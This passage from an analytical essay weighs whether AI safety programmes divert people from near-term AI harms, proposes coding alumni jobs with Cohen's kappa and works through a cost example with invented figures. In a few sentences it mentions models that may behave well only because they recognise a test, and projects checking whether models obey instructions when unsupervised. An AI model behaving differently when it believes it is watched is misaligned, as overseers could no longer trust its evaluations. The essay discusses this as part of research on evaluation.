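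*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as proof that the distraction claim is false, which is more than the result can show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as if they were human, is more careful. It accepts the finding about individuals but notes that institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts remain open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

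Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the political version. They split it into four effects that talk of existential risk is supposed to have:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates.
- It helps companies steer discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist.

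For each claimed effect, the seven researchers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it draws effort away from present harms. They judged the argument "largely unsupported". They agreed that investment in generative AI had soared, for instance, but thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They conceded that some trade-offs exist. A developer worried about bias might clean a model's training data, for example, while one worried about loss of control might think that pointless. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

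Some of their political evidence is out of date. They pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a later bill on advanced models. Silva and Oduro cite it, along with a similar law in New York, as a sign that policy has moved towards catastrophic risk. But a new law on one danger does not show that legislators dropped a law on another. Testing for that would mean counting bills, hearings and enforcement staff for each kind of harm over several years, and checking whether the counts for one fall when the counts for the other rise.

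Campaigners may also win more public support by talking about near-term harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

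### Whether catastrophic risk is larger or more neglected

Defenders of the programmes can accept some diversion from near-term harms and argue that it is worthwhile. 80,000 Hours set out its case for working on existential risk in Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. One argument is the scale of the potential harm. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

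However, a funder needs to know how much a grant reduces the risk, not only how large the risk is. Suppose that a $1 million programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800 lives on average, at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 of a life, at $1.25 million each. Both probabilities are made up, and no study could show which is closer to the truth. Near-term work could easily save a life for less than $1.25 million, but would have difficulty doing so for less than $1,250.

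Silva and Oduro also dispute who decides what is catastrophic. In their view, anti-Black racism has already had catastrophic effects, and a field that leaves it out has set its scope according to who is harmed. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths can reject this, but caring only about that number is a moral position, and the scale of extinction does not prove it.

The claim that catastrophic risk is neglected has weakened. In 2020, the ten conferences published nine ethics papers for every safety paper, but by 2025 they published slightly more safety papers than ethics papers. Neglect is therefore no longer a reason to fund AI safety in general. The study counted 28 papers on scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, compared with 761 on interpretability. This suggests that some parts of AI safety are still neglected, at least at conferences, and supports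 training people in those subjects rather than in interpretability.

Near-term and catastrophic harms also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how present systems could make other existential dangers worse. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. It suggests that people should care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. A programme with 40 places can care about both, but it still has to decide who gets those places.

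### Sorting jobs and projects by harm

Much of this dispute continues because nobody publishes detailed enough data on what alumni work on. A programme could check whether it neglects near-term harms by sorting its alumni's jobs and projects into five groups: near-term harms, catastrophic risk, both, general work that could apply to either, and work unrelated to harm from AI. The group for both is necessary because some near-term and catastrophic harms differ only in scale. For example, a model that can break into computers helps thieves today and could help someone attack a power grid.

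Coders, the people who do the sorting, should judge each person's work and ignore the employer's reputation. Someone at a company known for warning of catastrophe may spend the year reducing unsafe medical advice. Coders should record the stated motive separately, since researchers can describe the same experiment as a study of present systems or as preparation for future ones.

Two coders should work independently, from written rules, without knowing which programme each person attended. Their rate of agreement is misleading by itself because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

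κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Silva and Oduro's results suggest that the rules should use concrete questions, because these get more consistent answers. When a second language model repeated their classification, kappa was 0.70 for whether a paper mentioned harm to people, but 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was an important aim of the paper. "Which harm would be less likely if this project succeeded?" is therefore a better question than "Is this person concerned about catastrophe?"

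Language models could sort thousands of job advertisements cheaply, with people checking a sample. Silva and Oduro had one person judge 131 cases in which their two models disagreed, and that person agreed with the original label in 73% of them. Checking only disagreements would miss cases in which both models made the same mistake, so the sample should also include some on which they agreed.

The same method would show whether 80,000 Hours' change of strategy affected the share of its listings that address near-term AI harms. If that share fell from 10% before 2025 to 5% afterwards, comparing about 430 listings from each period would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

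### A worked example with 40 evaluators

Suppose a course for evaluators costs $1 million and 40 people finish it. A year after they start work, 30 are evaluating AI systems and 10 are doing unrelated work. These figures are invented.

Two coders sort the 30 evaluators' main projects and agree on 24 of them, or 80%. Given how often each coder used each group, they would have agreed on 27% by chance:

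κ = (0.80 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.73

Researchers usually consider that substantial agreement. A project like Nadia's, which tests whether models obey instructions when unsupervised, is one of the six in dispute. One coder classifies it as catastrophic risk because it concerns loss of control. The other classifies it as general because the same fault could make an office assistant ignore a customer's privacy settings. A third person settles the six cases.

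| Harm addressed | Evaluators | Example of a project |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 10 | Unsafe medical advice from a chatbot |
| Catastrophic | 9 | Help with making a biological weapon |
| Both | 4 | Breaking into computer networks |
| General | 7 | Whether a model recognises that it is being tested |

Fourteen of the 40 graduates are working on near-term harms, counting the four whose projects address both. To find out whether the course diverted people from this work, the coders also sort the jobs of 40 applicants who narrowly missed a place, and find eight working on near-term harms. The best estimate is that the course added six people to this work. If 20 of those applicants had been doing it, the estimate would be that the course took six away. With groups this small, the real effect could be anything from a loss of about two people to a gain of about 14, so the organisers would need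 to combine several rounds to get a more precise estimate.

The next step is to trace whether the evaluators' findings changed anything. Nine of the 14 sent a report to someone who could act on it. In five cases, the company changed its product or a regulator changed a rule. One company had already planned its change, according to its own dated records, so four changes followed from an evaluator's work.

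A product that improves after a report may have improved for other reasons, so each case needs a comparison. Suppose that an evaluator finds unsafe answers to 6% of medical questions and tells the company, and that the next version gives unsafe answers to 1%. Over the same months, the rate for similar chatbots whose makers received no report falls from 6% to 4%. The best estimate of the report's effect is then

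(6 − 1) − (6 − 4) = 3 percentage points

If people ask that chatbot 200,000 such questions a year, the report prevents about 6,000 unsafe answers. Finding out how many injuries it prevents would require knowing how often people follow the advice.

To work out the cost, the researchers first divide the $1 million among the 30 people who became evaluators, so that it includes the money spent on the ten who did not. The 14 who work on near-term harms account for about $467,000. The six additional evaluators also need salaries, which at $80,000 each come to $480,000. The course deserves credit for six-fourteenths of the four changes, or about 1.7. Each change therefore cost

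($467,000 + $480,000) / 1.7 ≈ $550,000

A consumer group that tests chatbots for the same harms spends $1 million a year and brings about four changes of similar importance, at $250,000 each. The course's cost per change would fall to about $420,000 after a second year at the same rate, because the training is a one-time cost. It could never fall below $280,000, the cost of the salaries alone, so a donor who cares only about these harms should support the consumer group.

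That conclusion could be wrong if the consumer group has run out of evaluators to hire. Its average cost would then be a poor guide to what another $1 million would achieve, and training more evaluators might be the only way for it to grow. The researchers would also need to check that the changes are comparable, since a fix to a chatbot with 50 million users matters more than a new rule at one hospital.

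### Why near-term results are easier to observe

The comparison with the consumer group gives no credit for the nine evaluators who work only on catastrophic risk, whose results are much harder to count. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that safety researchers often have to show that a system will never do something, while most AI researchers have to show that it can. Safety researchers cannot let a catastrophe happen in order to study it, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

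Showing that a failure is rare also takes many tests. If a failure has not occurred in *n* independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it occurs in fewer than one use in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests with no failures. By contrast, 500 questions are enough to show that a chatbot gives unsafe answers about 6% of the time.

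The final outcome is even less informative. Suppose the programmes together halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one then rises from about 90% to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the programmes work, so funders would learn almost nothing from them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the ease of assessing work on present systems as one reason for a broader field. That ease is a good reason to expect more reliable research on those systems. But if funders paid only for results they could observe, programmes on catastrophic risk would lose their funding even if they were doing the most good, and the choice of measure would have settled the dispute over priorities without any argument. A funder can also prejudge the dispute in the other direction by giving catastrophic topics a hundred times the weight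 of others, as the Center for AI Safety's model did for some subjects.

A fairer report would list results for each kind of harm separately and let readers apply their own weights. Funders could then compare evaluators of medical chatbots with others who work on unsafe advice, and evaluators of biological risk with others who work on weapons. Both groups can report whether a company delayed a release, added a safeguard or rewrote a policy because of a finding, and whether the change would have happened anyway. Such changes don't show that anyone is safer, but people can observe them for either kind of harm.

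They can also report whether anyone outside the project has checked the finding. Such checks matter most where nobody can wait for the final outcome. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the method. The sample is tiny, and one person did all the coding.

Programmes that aim to prevent catastrophe should lose funding if coders find that most of their graduates do general work that no company, regulator or other researcher has used. The fact that few graduates reduce fraud or discrimination is not a reason to cut these programmes' funding.
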